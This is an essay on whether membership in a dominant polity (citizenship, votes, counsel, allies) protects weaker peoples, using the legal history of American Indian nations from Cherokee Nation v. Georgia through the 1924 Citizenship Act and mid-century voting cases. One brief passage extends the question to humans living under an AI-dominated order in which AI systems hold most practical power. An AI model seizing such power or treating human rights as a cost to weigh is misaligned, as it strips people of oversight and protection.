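# Membership in the dominant polity and the legal protection of weaker parties

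## The claim and the legal position of Indian tribes behind it

The membership claim holds that a dominant polity's courts and publics protect weaker parties mainly once those parties have citizenship, votes, lawyers or allies inside it. A polity is a political community with its own government, its own law and a rule for who belongs. Membership here means any recognized position inside a polity that lets its holder press claims there. The Indian nations of the United States are the main test case for the claim because they have had nearly every possible relation to the country around them, as treaty partners, military enemies, wards and finally citizens who also belong to governments of their own.

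Legal protection here means a right that a court or official upholds against the dominant side and that someone then enforces. A treaty clause that nobody enforces does not meet this definition.

The claim comes in two strengths. On the strong version there is no protection without membership, so a single clear case of a court protecting outsiders would sink it. On the weak version membership only makes protection more likely. That is much easier to believe and much harder to test, since a few counterexamples leave it standing. Both versions rest on the same argument:

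1. Protecting a weaker people costs the dominant side something, such as land, revenue or a free hand.
2. Officials bear that cost only when someone inside the polity can bring the case or punish them for refusing.
3. Outsiders can do neither.

So outsiders go without protection. With "usually" written into the last two premises, the argument yields the weak version.

Few people would deny that protecting outsiders requires giving something up. The claim about what motivates officials is easier to dispute. A judge may protect outsiders because she takes a legal text seriously, out of conscience, or because a ruling for them also settles a quarrel among insiders. Outsiders may also have some power of their own, such as an army, trade goods, or a rival empire to side with.

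The strong version of the claim could also be made true by definition. Whenever a court protects anyone, one insider has argued the case and another, the judge, has decided it. If every such person counts as an ally, no counterexample is possible, and the strong version is true but uninformative. It therefore matters a good deal which kind of place a people held.

A legal person is a being or body, such as a company, that can hold rights and duties in law, whether or not it is a citizen. Standing to sue is narrower and means a court's recognition that a party may bring a particular case. Citizenship is formal membership in the polity and carries whatever rights the polity's law gives its members. The vote is a share in choosing lawmakers, and citizenship does not guarantee it. Congress made all Indians born in the United States citizens in 1924, but decades passed before all fifty states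 let them vote, according to the Native American Rights Fund's *The Promise of Citizenship* (2024). Counsel means a lawyer who can put a claim in terms that the court accepts. Allies are insiders, such as missionaries, legislators or ordinary voters, who press the claims of people with too little power to press their own.

### Treaties, and a suit the Court would not hear

At first the United States dealt with Indian nations much as it dealt with foreign ones. It ratified about 368 treaties with them between 1778 and 1868, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*, and George Washington and his secretary of war accepted the tribes as self-governing polities. The treaties were also the main way the country acquired tribal land, which helps to explain why treaty-making lasted so long. But Jacobs (2024), in *Voting rights of American Indians*, calls tribal sovereignty a legal fiction that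 led courts to avoid treating Indian land claims as vested property, which would have given the tribes a stronger claim in court. If he is right, being outside the polity deprived the tribes of a protection that its members could count on.

The Cherokee learned in court how much their treaties protected them. In 1828 and 1829 Georgia passed laws that divided Cherokee country among five of its counties and annulled Cherokee law. A Cherokee officer who carried out a death sentence under Cherokee law would hang for murder. Cherokee residents could no longer testify in a case that involved a white person from outside the nation. The Cherokee asked the president for help, and he replied that he had no power to protect them against Georgia. John Ross, their principal chief, then signed a bill asking the Supreme Court for an injunction. The Constitution lets the Court hear disputes between a state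 of the Union and a foreign state, so the Cherokee sued as a foreign state.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cherokee Nation v. State of Georgia* (1831), Chief Justice John Marshall wrote for the majority that the Cherokee were a state, a distinct political society that could govern itself and answer for its engagements, but not a foreign state. Their land lay within the boundaries of the United States, and in their treaties they had accepted its protection and its control of their trade. The Constitution's commerce clause also lists foreign nations, the several states and the Indian tribes separately, which made it hard to read "foreign" elsewhere in the document as including the tribes. Marshall suggested the term "domestic dependent nations", and compared their relation to the United States to that of "a ward to his guardian". Among the signs of dependence he cited was a clause in the 1785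 Treaty of Hopewell that allowed the Cherokee to send a deputy to Congress, so the closest thing they had to representation on paper became one of the reasons for not hearing their case.

The Court denied the motion without ruling on whether Georgia's laws were valid. Marshall also doubted that a court could restrain a state's legislature and its physical force, because such an order "savors too much of the exercise of political power."

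The Cherokee lost because they lacked standing to sue, although they had most of the other things a litigant needs. They had legal personality, since the Court accepted them as a people who could make treaties and answer for breaking them. They had able counsel in John Sergeant and William Wirt, while Georgia sent no lawyer. They also had the sympathy of the chief justice, who could scarcely imagine a case more likely to excite it. EBSCO's *Cherokee Nation v. Georgia* traces their forced removal west, the Trail of Tears, to this ruling. That is probably too direct, since the Court ruled against Georgia a year later in *Worcester v. Georgia* and the removal went ahead anyway.

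Justice William Johnson, who wrote separately, was blunter about what would be lost by protecting the Cherokee. He reasoned that while Indians lived by hunting, they would move on when the game ran out, and the right to take over their land would then be worth having. If they settled permanently on farms, that prospect would disappear. By 1831 the Cherokee had farms, schools, courts and a written constitution.

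### The end of treaty-making, and *Lone Wolf*

In 1871 the House of Representatives ended nearly a century of treaty-making with Indian tribes by attaching a rider to an appropriations bill, according to DocsTeach's *Indian Appropriations Act*. Under the provision, which remains in the U.S. Code as *Future treaties with Indian tribes*, no tribe counts any longer as an independent nation "with whom the United States may contract by treaty", though treaties ratified before the change keep their force. Congress did not consult tribal leaders about the change. It continued to make agreements with tribes, which both houses now approved as ordinary legislation.

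The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903) showed how much force the old treaties kept. The Kiowa and Comanche had agreed to the Medicine Lodge treaty in 1867, and the Apache joined them on its reservation. Under article 12, no later cession of the common land was valid unless three fourths of the adult men signed it. In 1892 federal commissioners collected 456 signatures for an agreement to give up the reservation. In return, each member would get a plot of land, and the tribes would get two million dollars for the surplus, some 2.15 million acres fit for farming and grazing. The government's agent certified that there were 562 adult men, so by that count 81 percent had signed. Years later the secretary of the interior checked a payment roll from early 1893 and found 639 men aged twenty-one and over, or 725 aged eighteen and over. The agreement was 23 signatures short on the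 first count and 87 short on the second.

The tribes also charged that interpreters had misled them by promising $2.50 an acre when the agreement paid about $1. They took their objections to congressional committees. In 1899 a council of 571 men protested again and sent Congress a memorial. Congress still enacted the agreement in June 1900, in an act whose title mentioned only a different reservation, in Idaho. Lone Wolf, a Kiowa chief, sued on behalf of the three tribes, and while his appeal was pending, the president proclaimed the land open to settlers.

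Justice Edward White, writing for the Court, did not decide whether there had been fraud or too few signatures, because he thought neither mattered. He wrote that Congress had exercised plenary authority over the tribes from the beginning, and that this authority was political, could not be controlled by the courts, and included the power to override a treaty. The Court would presume that Congress had acted in good faith. If the tribes had been injured, their remedy was "an appeal to that body for redress and not to the courts".

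Few cases support the membership claim better than this one. The tribes had counsel, an unusually clear treaty clause, and a court that reached the legal question. They lost to a legislature that most Indians could not vote for, and the Court then told them to seek relief from that same legislature. Still, the record is not quite as bleak as the strong version of the claim requires. The 1899 memorial complained that the plots were too small for people who would have to live by raising cattle. The House committee had the memorial when it reported the bill that became the act of 1900, and that act set aside 480,000 acres of common grazing land, an area equal to more than a fifth of the surplus. People without votes seem to have gained something from Congress by petitioning, though far less than the treaty had promised them.

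*Lone Wolf* also complicates Jacobs's argument about sovereignty and property. The tribes claimed their land as property under the Fifth Amendment. White rejected the claim because of their "relation of dependency" on the government, and their status as separate nations played little part in his reasoning. The tribes' position between foreign nation and member of the polity seems to have carried the drawbacks of both, since the Cherokee had been too domestic to sue as a foreign state and the Kiowa were too dependent to hold their land against Congress.

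### Plenary power today

Plenary power, the doctrine that Congress has very broad authority over Indian affairs and can override treaties, is still law. The Court has never overturned *Lone Wolf*, although EBSCO's *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* notes that later rulings suggest limits involving property and due process. SCOTUSblog's *Conservative justices question the foundation of U.S. colonial rule* interprets the doctrine as allowing Congress to dissolve a tribe unilaterally, for any reason or none.

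Justice Amy Coney Barrett (2023), writing for the Court in *Haaland v. Brackeen*, traced Congress's power over the tribes to the Constitution's clauses on treaties and on commerce with the tribes, to the Constitution's structure, and to the "trust relationship", a duty of protection that the United States says it owes them. She insisted that the power "is not absolute", but conceded that the Court had rarely found a statute to exceed it and had never said what its limits are. *Indian Law After Brackeen* (2025) reports that the doctrine strikes many as made up. Two justices seem to agree. In November 2025 the Court declined to reconsider *United States v. Kagama*, an 1886 decision that helped launch the doctrine, and Gorsuch (2025), joined by Clarence Thomas, dissented in *Veneno v. United States*. He wrote that the theory "should make this Court blush" because it has no basis in the Constitution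 and comes from archaic prejudice.

The doctrine sometimes protects tribes. According to *Federal Indian Law as Method*, one principle that lawyers draw from Marshall's cases is that state law has no force in Indian country unless Congress allows it, which protects tribes from neighboring states like Georgia. The statute that Barrett's opinion upheld, the Indian Child Welfare Act of 1978, gives tribes a say in who raises Indian children. Because courts set so few limits on Congress, a tribe's treatment depends heavily on what Congress wants, and so on who can influence it. This is where one would most expect votes and allies to matter.

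### Why the claim is hard to test

Even if Indian nations fared better after they gained citizenship, votes and lawyers, these may not have been the cause. A state may admit a people only once it no longer fears them or wants their land. By then it has little to lose by protecting them, and officials might have done so anyway. Membership and better treatment would then both result from the state having less to lose.

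The debate over ending treaties gives some reason to take this seriously, because two officials tied recognition of the tribes to their strength. Ely S. Parker, then commissioner of Indian affairs, argued that a treaty needs parties with enough force to compel each other to keep it, and that the tribes no longer had it. Representative Aaron Sargent of California thought it might have made sense to make treaties with the great confederated nations of eighty or a hundred years before, but not with the small tribes of his own day. Parker was a Tonawanda Seneca, which is a reason to be careful about counting well-placed insiders as allies, though American Indian magazine leaves open whether he believed his argument or felt forced into it.

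But by 1871 few in Congress feared the tribes, while settlers, ranchers, mining companies and railroads wanted their land as much as ever. With the fear gone, taking the land had become easier, and the break-up of tribal landholding and *Lone Wolf* followed. So if membership and good treatment have a common cause, it is more likely to be a loss of interest in the land than a loss of fear.

The most useful cases are those in which membership and the cost of respecting a people's rights did not change together. If a people gained votes or lawyers while its land, fish or water was still worth taking, and courts then began to uphold its rights, that would count against the common-cause explanation. The strong version of the claim would be in doubt if courts protected a people that was still outside the polity. The order of events also matters, since treatment that improved before membership can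 hardly have resulted from it.

The same question applies to humans in an AI-dominated order, a society in which AI systems do most of the work and hold most of the practical power, whatever the law says. Could humans still be legal persons, parties to lawsuits, citizens, voters, clients, or friends of someone powerful? Would any of these positions protect their lives and property once doing so required the AI systems to give something up?

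## Citizenship: what the 1924 Act changed and why some nations refused it

A person can be a citizen without having the vote. In *Minor v. Happersett* (1875) the Supreme Court agreed that Virginia Minor was a citizen, but held that Missouri could still deny her the vote because she was a woman. Many constitutional protections do not depend on citizenship. The Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments promise due process to every "person", so the government must try a foreigner before imprisoning him for a crime, and pay him if it takes his house. Beyond this, a citizen mainly has a secure right to stay in the country, access to public office, and whatever extra consideration officials give to people they regard as their own.

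The history of the Indian nations offers something close to an experiment on that extra consideration. In June 1924 Congress gave citizenship to all Indians who did not already have it. It changed little else about their legal position, and outsiders still wanted their land, timber and water. If citizenship by itself protects people, their treatment should have improved.

### Becoming a citizen before 1924

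Before 1924 the United States usually required Indians to give something up for citizenship. Some treaties of the removal period offered it to Indians who stayed behind when their tribe went west. According to *I. America's Crusade to Wipe Out the Savages*, the tribe often had to sell its land and accept individual plots in return, and such grants were hardly consensual because the alternative was forced removal.

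An Indian could not gain a citizen's rights simply by leaving his tribe and claiming them. John Elk, a Winnebago living in Omaha, tried to register to vote in 1880, and the registrar, Charles Wilkins, refused him. According to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *This Day in Supreme Court History*, Elk claimed that he was a citizen under the Fourteenth Amendment, because he was born in the United States and had renounced his allegiance to his tribe, and that as a citizen he had a right to vote under the Fifteenth. He may not have acted alone. According to a 1904 account reproduced in *SCOTUS Confirms Constitutional Birthright Citizenship Right over Four Dissenters* (2026), on the Indian law blog Turtle Talk, a reformer named Tibbles talked Elk into going to the polls to advance the Indian cause.

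In *Elk v. Wilkins* (1884), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled seven to two that Elk was not a citizen. The Fourteenth Amendment makes citizens of people born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Justice Horace Gray reasoned that a child born into a tribe owed allegiance to the tribe, and so was no more subject to that jurisdiction than an ambassador's child. Elk could not become a citizen just by leaving his tribe, because joining a nation requires its consent, and the United States had not consented by treaty or statute. Justice John Marshall Harlan agreed with Gray about Elk's status at birth. According to Oxford University Press' *American Constitutionalism*, he dissented because he thought the Civil Rights Act of 1866 had naturalized Elk. Harlan complained that the majority's view left a man like Elk without any political community.

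*Elk* appears to be good evidence for the membership claim, since a man with a lawyer and probably some friends lost because he was not a citizen. But the law scholar Alexandra Fay, in an abstract that Turtle Talk reproduces, finds both racist paternalism and respect for tribal sovereignty in Gray's reasoning, which seems right. Gray kept Elk from voting on the ground that tribes were separate polities with their own members, and opponents of the 1924 Act made the same argument forty years later.

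Congress opened a wider route to citizenship in 1887 with the General Allotment Act, which divided reservations into private plots, usually 160 acres for the head of a family. The government held the plots in trust for 25 years and could buy the "surplus" land and sell it to settlers. Indians who took plots became citizens, so the policy that gave them citizenship also broke up their land. At ceremonies in 1916 and 1917, federal officials had men shoot a "last arrow" and then put their hands to a plow to mark that they were now citizens and full owners. A full owner could sell his land, and the county could tax it and seize it if he failed to pay. Tribal landholdings fell from about 138 million acres in 1887 to about 78 million in 1900 and about 48 million in 1934. Two thirds of the loss had occurred by 1900, a generation before the Citizenship Act.

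For a while it was unclear whether the government could still treat a citizen as a ward. In 1905 the Supreme Court held that it could not. It freed a man named Heff, who had sold liquor to an Indian with an allotment, because the buyer was now a citizen and no longer under federal guardianship. Congress responded the next year by postponing citizenship for new allottees until their trust period ended. The Court then overruled its 1905 decision in *United States v. Nice* (1916), a case about the sale of liquor to a Sioux on his trust allotment on the Rosebud reservation in South Dakota. The Court held that taking an allotment did not dissolve a man's relation to his tribe. *C. Treating the Indians as American Citizens* quotes its key statement that citizenship "is not incompatible with tribal existence or continued guardianship".

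*Nice* helped Indians in one way, since they could now be citizens and remain members of their tribes. But it also meant that Congress could grant citizenship without giving up any of its power over the people who received it, so the grant was unlikely to do much for them. Eight years later Congress granted citizenship to all Indians.

### The Act of June 2, 1924

The Indian Citizenship Act is a single sentence that declares "all non citizen Indians born within the territorial limits of the United States" to be citizens and adds that this does not impair "the right of any Indian to tribal or other property". The act's title still refers to authorizing the secretary of the interior to issue certificates of citizenship, but the text made them all citizens automatically, whether or not they had asked. According to DocsTeach, this affected about 125,000 of the roughly 300,000 Indians in the country.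 The others had already become citizens through allotment, marriage, military service or special statutes.

Under the property clause, Indians no longer had to leave a tribe or give up a share of its land to become citizens. Support for the act had several sources. Thousands of Indians had served in the First World War, and Congress had offered citizenship to the veterans in 1919. Progressive senators regarded the Interior Department and its Indian bureau as corrupt and inefficient, and wanted to end their control over citizenship decisions. The Indian Rights Association, a mostly white reform group, wanted Indians to be both citizens and wards, and pushed for the property clause. Nipo Strongheart, a performer who lectured on Native life, gathered tens of thousands of signatures, though the results later disappointed him. Native people did little of the lobbying. The act's sponsor, Representative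 Homer Snyder of New York, told the House that the Indians of his state were very much opposed to it and that he was willing to take the responsibility.

Snyder also assured the House that the bill would not change any state's voting rules. DocsTeach judges the act's overall effect on Native rights to have been minimal. It says the property clause even did some harm, because later officials inferred from Indians' continuing tribal ties that they were not full citizens and could do without some of a citizen's rights.

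### How Congress and the courts treated the new citizens

Things did improve in one respect when Congress ended allotment in 1934 and let tribes keep what land they had left. The timing fits the claim that membership protects weaker parties, but the push came mostly from reformers who had taken over the Indian bureau, and it is hard to see how citizenship contributed.

The worst reversal was the policy of termination, which Congress adopted in the name of citizenship. In August 1953 it resolved to make Indians subject to the same laws as other citizens, with the same privileges and responsibilities, and to end their status as wards as quickly as possible. Senator Arthur Watkins of Utah, who led the campaign, compared termination to the emancipation of the slaves. For each tribe it chose, Congress ended the federal trust over the land, cut off federal services, and put the members under state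 law and taxes. Over the next decade or so it terminated more than a hundred tribes and bands, with over 11,000 members and at least 1.3 million acres.

The Menominee of Wisconsin, one of the larger tribes on the list, had a forest, a sawmill and a hospital. They had also won a judgment against the government for mismanaging the forest, and wanted to pay each member $1,500 from it. Watkins told them they would have to accept termination first. When it took effect in 1961, the hospital closed, and the company that now owned the tribe's land began to sell lakeshore lots to outsiders to cover its taxes. The Menominee had all been citizens for decades, but this did not stop Congress. Watkins and his colleagues could use their citizenship to argue for termination, by presenting the tribe's special protections as a mark of inferiority that no other citizen had to bear.

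*Tee-Hit-Ton Indians v. United States* (1955) concerned property more directly. The Tee-Hit-Ton, a Tlingit clan of sixty or seventy people in southeastern Alaska, claimed some 350,000 acres that their ancestors had occupied before the Russians or the Americans came. In 1951 the government sold timber from this land to a pulp company, and the clan sought compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without paying for it. Justice Stanley Reed, writing for a majority of six, held that the government owed the clan nothing because Congress had never recognized its ownership by treaty or statute. Without such recognition, he wrote, aboriginal title was "not a property right" but a right of occupancy, which the United States could end whenever it chose. The opinion also noted that similar claims, with interest, ran into the billions of dollars.

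An earlier case helps show how little citizenship contributed here. In 1917 the government requisitioned a Russian company's contracts for two ships under construction. By the time the company sued, the United States did not recognize the government in Moscow, but in *Russian Volunteer Fleet v. United States* (1931) the Court held that the Fifth Amendment still entitled the company to compensation. A foreign company could therefore claim payment when a clan of American citizens could not, because they claimed different kinds of rights. The company had a contract that any American business might hold, whereas the clan's title came from outside American law and belonged to a group. Citizenship secures, at best, the rights that citizens in general have, and most of what Indian nations stood to lose was of another kind.

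The wartime treatment of Japanese Americans is evidence that citizenship does not always protect even ordinary individual rights, such as freedom from imprisonment without a charge. In 1942 the army began to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, and the government confined most of them in camps. About two thirds were citizens by birth. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944) the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion by six votes to three. The government interned some German and Italian nationals after individual hearings but left the great majority at home, so most of these citizens of enemy countries kept more of their liberty than Americans of Japanese descent did. WXXI News' *What the Supreme Court did on the final day of its term* (2026) notes that children born in the camps were automatically American citizens.

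Even then, citizenship offered some protection. On the same day as *Korematsu*, the Court held unanimously in *Ex parte Endo* that the government had no authority to go on detaining a citizen whose loyalty it conceded. Mitsuye Endo won because she was such a citizen, but by then she had been confined for more than two years. The army had also announced the end of the mass exclusion the day before the ruling, so the decision changed little for the government.

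Better evidence that citizenship matters comes from routine cases. In *Citizenship and Punishment* (2014), the sociologists Michael Light, Michael Massoglia and Ryan King compared the sentences that federal courts gave to citizens and noncitizens. In 2008, 96 percent of convicted noncitizens went to prison, compared with 85 percent of convicted citizens. The two groups commit different offenses and have different records, so the raw gap proves little. But after adjustment for such differences, citizenship still predicted the sentence, and more strongly than race or ethnicity did. Much of the apparent gap between white and Hispanic defendants was due to citizenship. The penalty for being a noncitizen grew over time and was largest in court districts where the noncitizen population was growing.

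The last finding is the most interesting for the membership claim because it suggests that outsiders do worse as insiders notice more of them. Some of the difference may arise because judges can't easily give probation to a man whom immigration officers are waiting to deport. The noncitizens in the study also had lawyers, hearings and a right to appeal, so the study compares better and worse treatment within one system. It supports the weak version of the claim in a setting where the government gives up almost nothing by being lenient toward any one defendant, and it provides much less evidence about a dispute over who owns a forest.

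### The case for refusing

The strongest opposition to the 1924 Act came from the Haudenosaunee, also known as the Iroquois or the Six Nations, whose homeland spans the border between New York and Canada. On December 30, 1924, the chiefs of the Onondaga, one of the six, wrote to President Calvin Coolidge. Cayuga Nation's *Indian Citizenship Act 1924* (2026) quotes a passage in which they protest as "a party to the treaty between the United States and the Six Nation Indians" and object that the law abrogates three sections of that treaty, which they date to 1792. They were writing as one government to another, and they asked for the law's repeal rather than for the vote or better terms.

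Clinton Rickard, a Tuscarora chief, opposed the 1924 Act as a violation of Haudenosaunee sovereignty, not out of hostility to the United States, for which he had fought in the Philippines. "Our citizenship was in our own nations", he wrote in his memoir, *Fighting Tuscarora* (1973). His people wished to remain treaty Indians and had little desire to vote in another nation's elections. In *Challenging American Boundaries* (2004), the political scientist Kevin Bruyneel treats the Act as a gift that many of its recipients had not asked for and some did not want. Accepting it also seemed to mean accepting the United States' right to decide who belonged to which nation.

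The nations that refused citizenship saw it as a trade of treaty rights for the rights of citizens. A treaty binds two nations, and in principle neither can change it alone. The rights it creates belong to the whole nation, including members not yet born. A citizen's rights belong to individuals and come from the constitution and statutes of the United States, and Congress can amend the statutes when it likes. In 1924 Indians made up fewer than three in every thousand people in the United States, so even with full voting rights they could not have hoped to control Congress. Citizenship would also turn any quarrel between the two nations into a domestic matter between a government and some of its own people.

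Rickard had seen the last danger firsthand. Levi General, who held the title Deskaheh, was a Cayuga chief from the Six Nations community at Grand River in Ontario. In 1923 he traveled to Geneva to bring a complaint against Canada before the League of Nations. Britain and Canada kept it off the agenda by arguing that it was an internal affair. In the fall of 1924 Canada replaced the hereditary council at Grand River with an elected one. Deskaheh died the next year at Rickard's home.

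One objection to refusing citizenship is that treaties gave these nations little protection by then. Under *Lone Wolf*, Congress could already override a treaty whenever it wished, and the Act made their members citizens whether or not they accepted it. When Warren Green, an Onondaga, argued during the Second World War that he was not a citizen and that the army had no right to draft him, a federal appeals court held that the 1924 Act had made him one, and that a later statute prevails over a treaty anyway. In 1960 the Supreme Court let New York's power authority take several hundred acres of Rickard's own Tuscarora reservation for a reservoir. Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that "Great nations, like great men, should keep their word", but the Tuscarora lost the land and received money for it.

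Still, later courts sometimes revive a treaty right that one side has broken. In 1968, seven years after termination took effect for the Menominee, the Supreme Court held that they could still hunt and fish under their treaty of 1854, because Congress had never clearly said otherwise. Citizenship would not have given them this right, since other citizens of Wisconsin did not have it.

### Canada's offer

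Canada is a clearer test than the United States because its law spelled out what Indians would gain and lose by joining the dominant polity. Indians in Canada were already British subjects, but the law gave them a separate status, with reserve land, treaty benefits and many restrictions. Enfranchisement let a man leave that status and become an ordinary subject. The 1857 law required him to be over 21, literate, of good character and free of debt. He could then receive up to fifty acres of reserve land and a share of his band's money, but he and his family legally ceased to be Indians. Historians know of only one man, Elias Hill, who completed the process under that law. Later versions also attracted few people.

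In 1920, Canada's Parliament gave officials the power to enfranchise Indians without their consent, which ended their legal Indian status. Duncan Campbell Scott, who ran the Indian department, told a parliamentary committee that he wanted to continue until the body politic had absorbed every Indian in Canada and there was no Indian department left. Parliament repealed the power two years later and restored it in 1933, with an exception for treaty promises. Until 1985, an Indian woman who married a man without Indian status automatically lost her own.

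The Canadian government made its most generous offer in 1969, when status Indians were already citizens and had held the federal vote for nine years. Jean Chrétien, the minister of Indian affairs in Pierre Trudeau's government, presented a policy statement known as the White Paper. It proposed to repeal the Indian Act, close his department, transfer its services to the provinces and end the treaties. Indians would own their reserves and be citizens like everyone else. Trudeau, who seems to have sincerely meant this as equality, thought it made no sense for one part of a society to have a treaty with another.

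Indian leaders across Canada rejected the White Paper. Harold Cardinal, a young Cree who led the Indian Association of Alberta, attacked it in *The Unjust Society* (1969) as extermination through assimilation. In its counterproposal, *Citizens Plus* (1970), the association argued that Indians should have everything other citizens had and their treaty rights too. The government had withdrawn the White Paper by 1971. In 1982, while Chrétien was minister of justice, a new section of Canada's constitution recognized existing aboriginal and treaty rights, few of which might have remained if the leaders had accepted his 1969 offer.

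This is good evidence that refusing such a trade can benefit the people who refuse it, but not that refusing citizenship can. Those who refused Canada's offer were already Canadian citizens and voters, and they used the country's newspapers, lobbies and courts.

Native supporters of citizenship in the United States had made similar arguments. Carlos Montezuma, a Yavapai physician, wanted to abolish the Indian bureau and thought its agents used wardship to run people's lives. Charles Eastman, a Santee Dakota physician, firmly believed that Indians should both take part in American society and keep their own identity. These supporters thought Indians could belong to a treaty nation and also be American citizens. Treaties had not stopped allotment, and under wardship a tribe often needed federal approval even to hire a lawyer. The wording of the 1924 Act supports their view, since it took away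 neither tribal membership nor tribal property. The Menominee case also supports it, since Ada Deer and other Menominee lobbied Congress as citizens, and Congress restored the tribe in 1973.

The supporters were closer to the truth about what the act itself would do, since no tribe lost a treaty under it. But the nations that refused citizenship had understood how others would use the act. Congress could also have terminated tribes of noncitizens, though it would have found it harder to describe termination as equality.

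More recently, a United States court let a people refuse citizenship. People born in American Samoa are nationals of the United States but not citizens, and in *Tuaua v. United States* (2015) several of them sued for citizenship. The territory's elected government opposed them, partly because it feared that equality suits would overturn the rules that keep most land in Samoan hands. In an excerpt that Turtle Talk reproduces, the federal appeals court declined to "forcibly impose a compact of citizenship" on a people whose representatives did not want it, and cited the scholar Robert Porter on the harm that forced citizenship had done to Indigenous nations. The judges could easily respect this refusal because the burden fell on the individual Samoans who wanted to be citizens, not on the United States.

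### *Elk* in the birthright-citizenship litigation

On January 20, 2025, President Donald Trump issued an order that denied citizenship to children born in the United States if the mother was there unlawfully or temporarily and the father was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident. The dispute over the order brought *Elk* back to the Supreme Court. Trump's lawyers had to explain how a child born on American soil, and plainly bound by American law, could fail to be "subject to the jurisdiction" of the United States. *Elk* seemed to help. They argued that if birth within the country did not make John Elk a citizen, jurisdiction must mean more than being bound by American law, such as full political allegiance.

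Gregory Ablavsky and Bethany Berger reply in an abstract on Turtle Talk that this gets the history wrong. The congressmen who drafted the Fourteenth Amendment largely agreed that jurisdiction meant the power to impose laws. They disagreed about whether the United States had that power over Native nations, and most thought it did not. Children of immigrants have no separate government and territory between them and American law, so the comparison fails.

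The U.S. Supreme Court took much the same view in *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), which struck down the order on June 30. In a footnote, Chief Justice John Roberts limited *Elk* to the tribes, to which the United States had given up part of its jurisdiction, as it does for foreign diplomats. Five justices based the result on the Constitution. Justice Brett Kavanaugh cast the sixth vote on the basis of a statute alone and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), thought Congress could change that statute. Just Security reports that Trump and others have since urged Congress to do so.

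Roberts ended by calling citizenship "the right to have rights". The Tee-Hit-Ton and Fred Korematsu, who lost their cases despite being citizens, might have disputed that. His opinion also leaves *Elk* in place, so tribal members hold their citizenship under the 1924 Act and perhaps not under the Constitution. The law scholar Shunhe Wang, in another abstract on Turtle Talk, calls this a statutory privilege rather than a constitutional right. Roberts referred only to members of "19th-century Indian tribes", so a later court might decide that the Constitution now covers their descendants. Until one does, Congress could in theory stop extending citizenship to tribal members not yet born, and the tribes' surest protection against that is their influence on Congress.

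## The vote: when electoral weight brings protection

For most groups, influence over a legislature begins with votes. A politician who wants to stay in office has much more reason to please people who can help vote her out than people who cannot. Once a group gains the vote, candidates may compete for its support by offering roads, schools and public jobs. Sheriffs, prosecutors and other elected officials may become more careful about how they enforce the law against its members. Over time, legislators may write the group's rights into statutes, and presidents and governors may appoint judges who take those rights seriously.

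Money should be the easiest of these things to win. Cascio and Washington (2012) point out in *Valuing the Vote* that politicians can pay for roads and schools in several communities at once, but when they vote on a bill, they must take one side and disappoint voters on the other. Most disputes over treaty land or fishing rights also force politicians to take a side, so a tribe with votes should find it easier to get a new school than a forest back.

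A group that always votes together decides an election only when it is larger than the margin among the other voters. In a statewide race with 300,000 other voters, a group of 3,000 decides the result only if the others split more closely than 151,500 to 148,500, which is rare. In a legislative district with 10,000 other voters, the same group decides the result unless the others split more unevenly than 6,500 to 3,500. If the state redraws the map and spreads the group evenly over ten such districts, each has only 300 of its members, who decide the result only if the others split more closely than 5,150 to 4,850.

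The bloc also has to vote together and be willing to switch parties. If a third of its members vote the other way, its net weight falls from 3,000 to 1,000. If it always backs the same party, that party can take it for granted and the other party has little reason to seek its votes. So a small or scattered people usually gains little from voting, unless the law reserves seats for it, as New Zealand law does for Māori.

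### How states kept Native citizens from voting

Because the 1924 Act left voting rules to the states, several states with large Native populations kept turning Indians away from the polls. NARF lists residence on a reservation, tribal enrollment, taxation and incompetence among the grounds states used.

Arizona denied reservation Indians the vote on the ground of incompetence. Peter Porter and Rudolph Johnson, two Pima men from the Gila River reservation, tried to register in Pinal County, and the county recorder refused them. The state constitution barred anyone "under guardianship, non compos mentis or insane" from voting. In *Porter v. Hall* (1928), two of the three judges on Arizona's supreme court held that this clause covered the two men. Justice Alfred Lockwood accepted that they lived in Arizona, since the reservation lay within its boundaries. But the federal government regulated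 reservation Indians in ways it did not regulate white citizens, and the U.S. Supreme Court had been calling them wards since *Cherokee Nation*, so Lockwood concluded that the two men were under guardianship even though they were citizens.

Chief Justice Ross dissented, pointing out that John Marshall had written only that the tribes' relation to the United States "resembles" that of a ward to his guardian. Ross thought that only a real guardianship, which a court imposes on someone after a hearing, takes away a person's vote. He was surely right about the text, but 97 years after Marshall used the comparison to keep the Cherokee out of court, the majority used it to keep Porter and Johnson from voting. Lockwood added that they could vote as soon as the federal government released them from its care, which made their right to vote depend on a Congress they had no part in electing.

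New Mexico's constitution excluded "Indians not taxed" from voting. The state's attorney general, in *Opinion No. 24-3787*, maintained that no act of Congress could override this rule, and that anyone who registered such Indians could face prosecution. Under a Utah statute, people who lived on a reservation did not count as residents for voting purposes. The state's supreme court upheld the statute in *Allen v. Merrell* (1956), partly because reservation Indians paid few state taxes and had little to do with state government. The judges also worried that in some counties Indians might outnumber everyone else and use their votes to take control of the county's money. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to review the case, but Utah's legislature repealed the ban in 1957 before the justices could rule.

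Arizona's ban ended in 1948. Frank Harrison, a veteran of the Second World War, and Harry Austin, both from the Fort McDowell reservation, sued after another county recorder refused to register them. In *Harrison v. Laveen*, Justice Udall (1948) wrote for a unanimous court that *Porter* had been wrong. A guardian has custody of his ward and can tell him where to live and whose company to keep, but federal officials had no such power over Harrison and Austin. No other state's appeals court had read "guardianship" as Arizona's had. Udall also called the vote "the chief means whereby other rights may be safeguarded".

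Less than three weeks later, a federal court in Santa Fe ruled against New Mexico in *Trujillo v. Garley*. According to New Mexico Humanities, Miguel Trujillo was a former Marine sergeant who taught at a federal day school at Laguna Pueblo. An official had refused to register him that June. The judges noted that New Mexicans of any other race could vote even if they had never paid tax. Bronitsky's *Pueblo People Win the Right to Vote* gives Trujillo most of the credit, but he also had an exceptional lawyer, Felix Cohen, who had written the standard handbook on federal Indian law.

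The winners of these cases did not have votes, which counts against the idea that votes bring protection. They had lawyers and powerful supporters: the federal government, the American Civil Liberties Union and the National Congress of American Indians filed briefs for Harrison and Austin, and a committee appointed by President Harry Truman had already condemned the *Porter* decision. Military service helped too, at least with the public. Udall thought it legally irrelevant but still mentioned Ira Hayes, a Pima who had helped to raise the flag on Iwo Jima.

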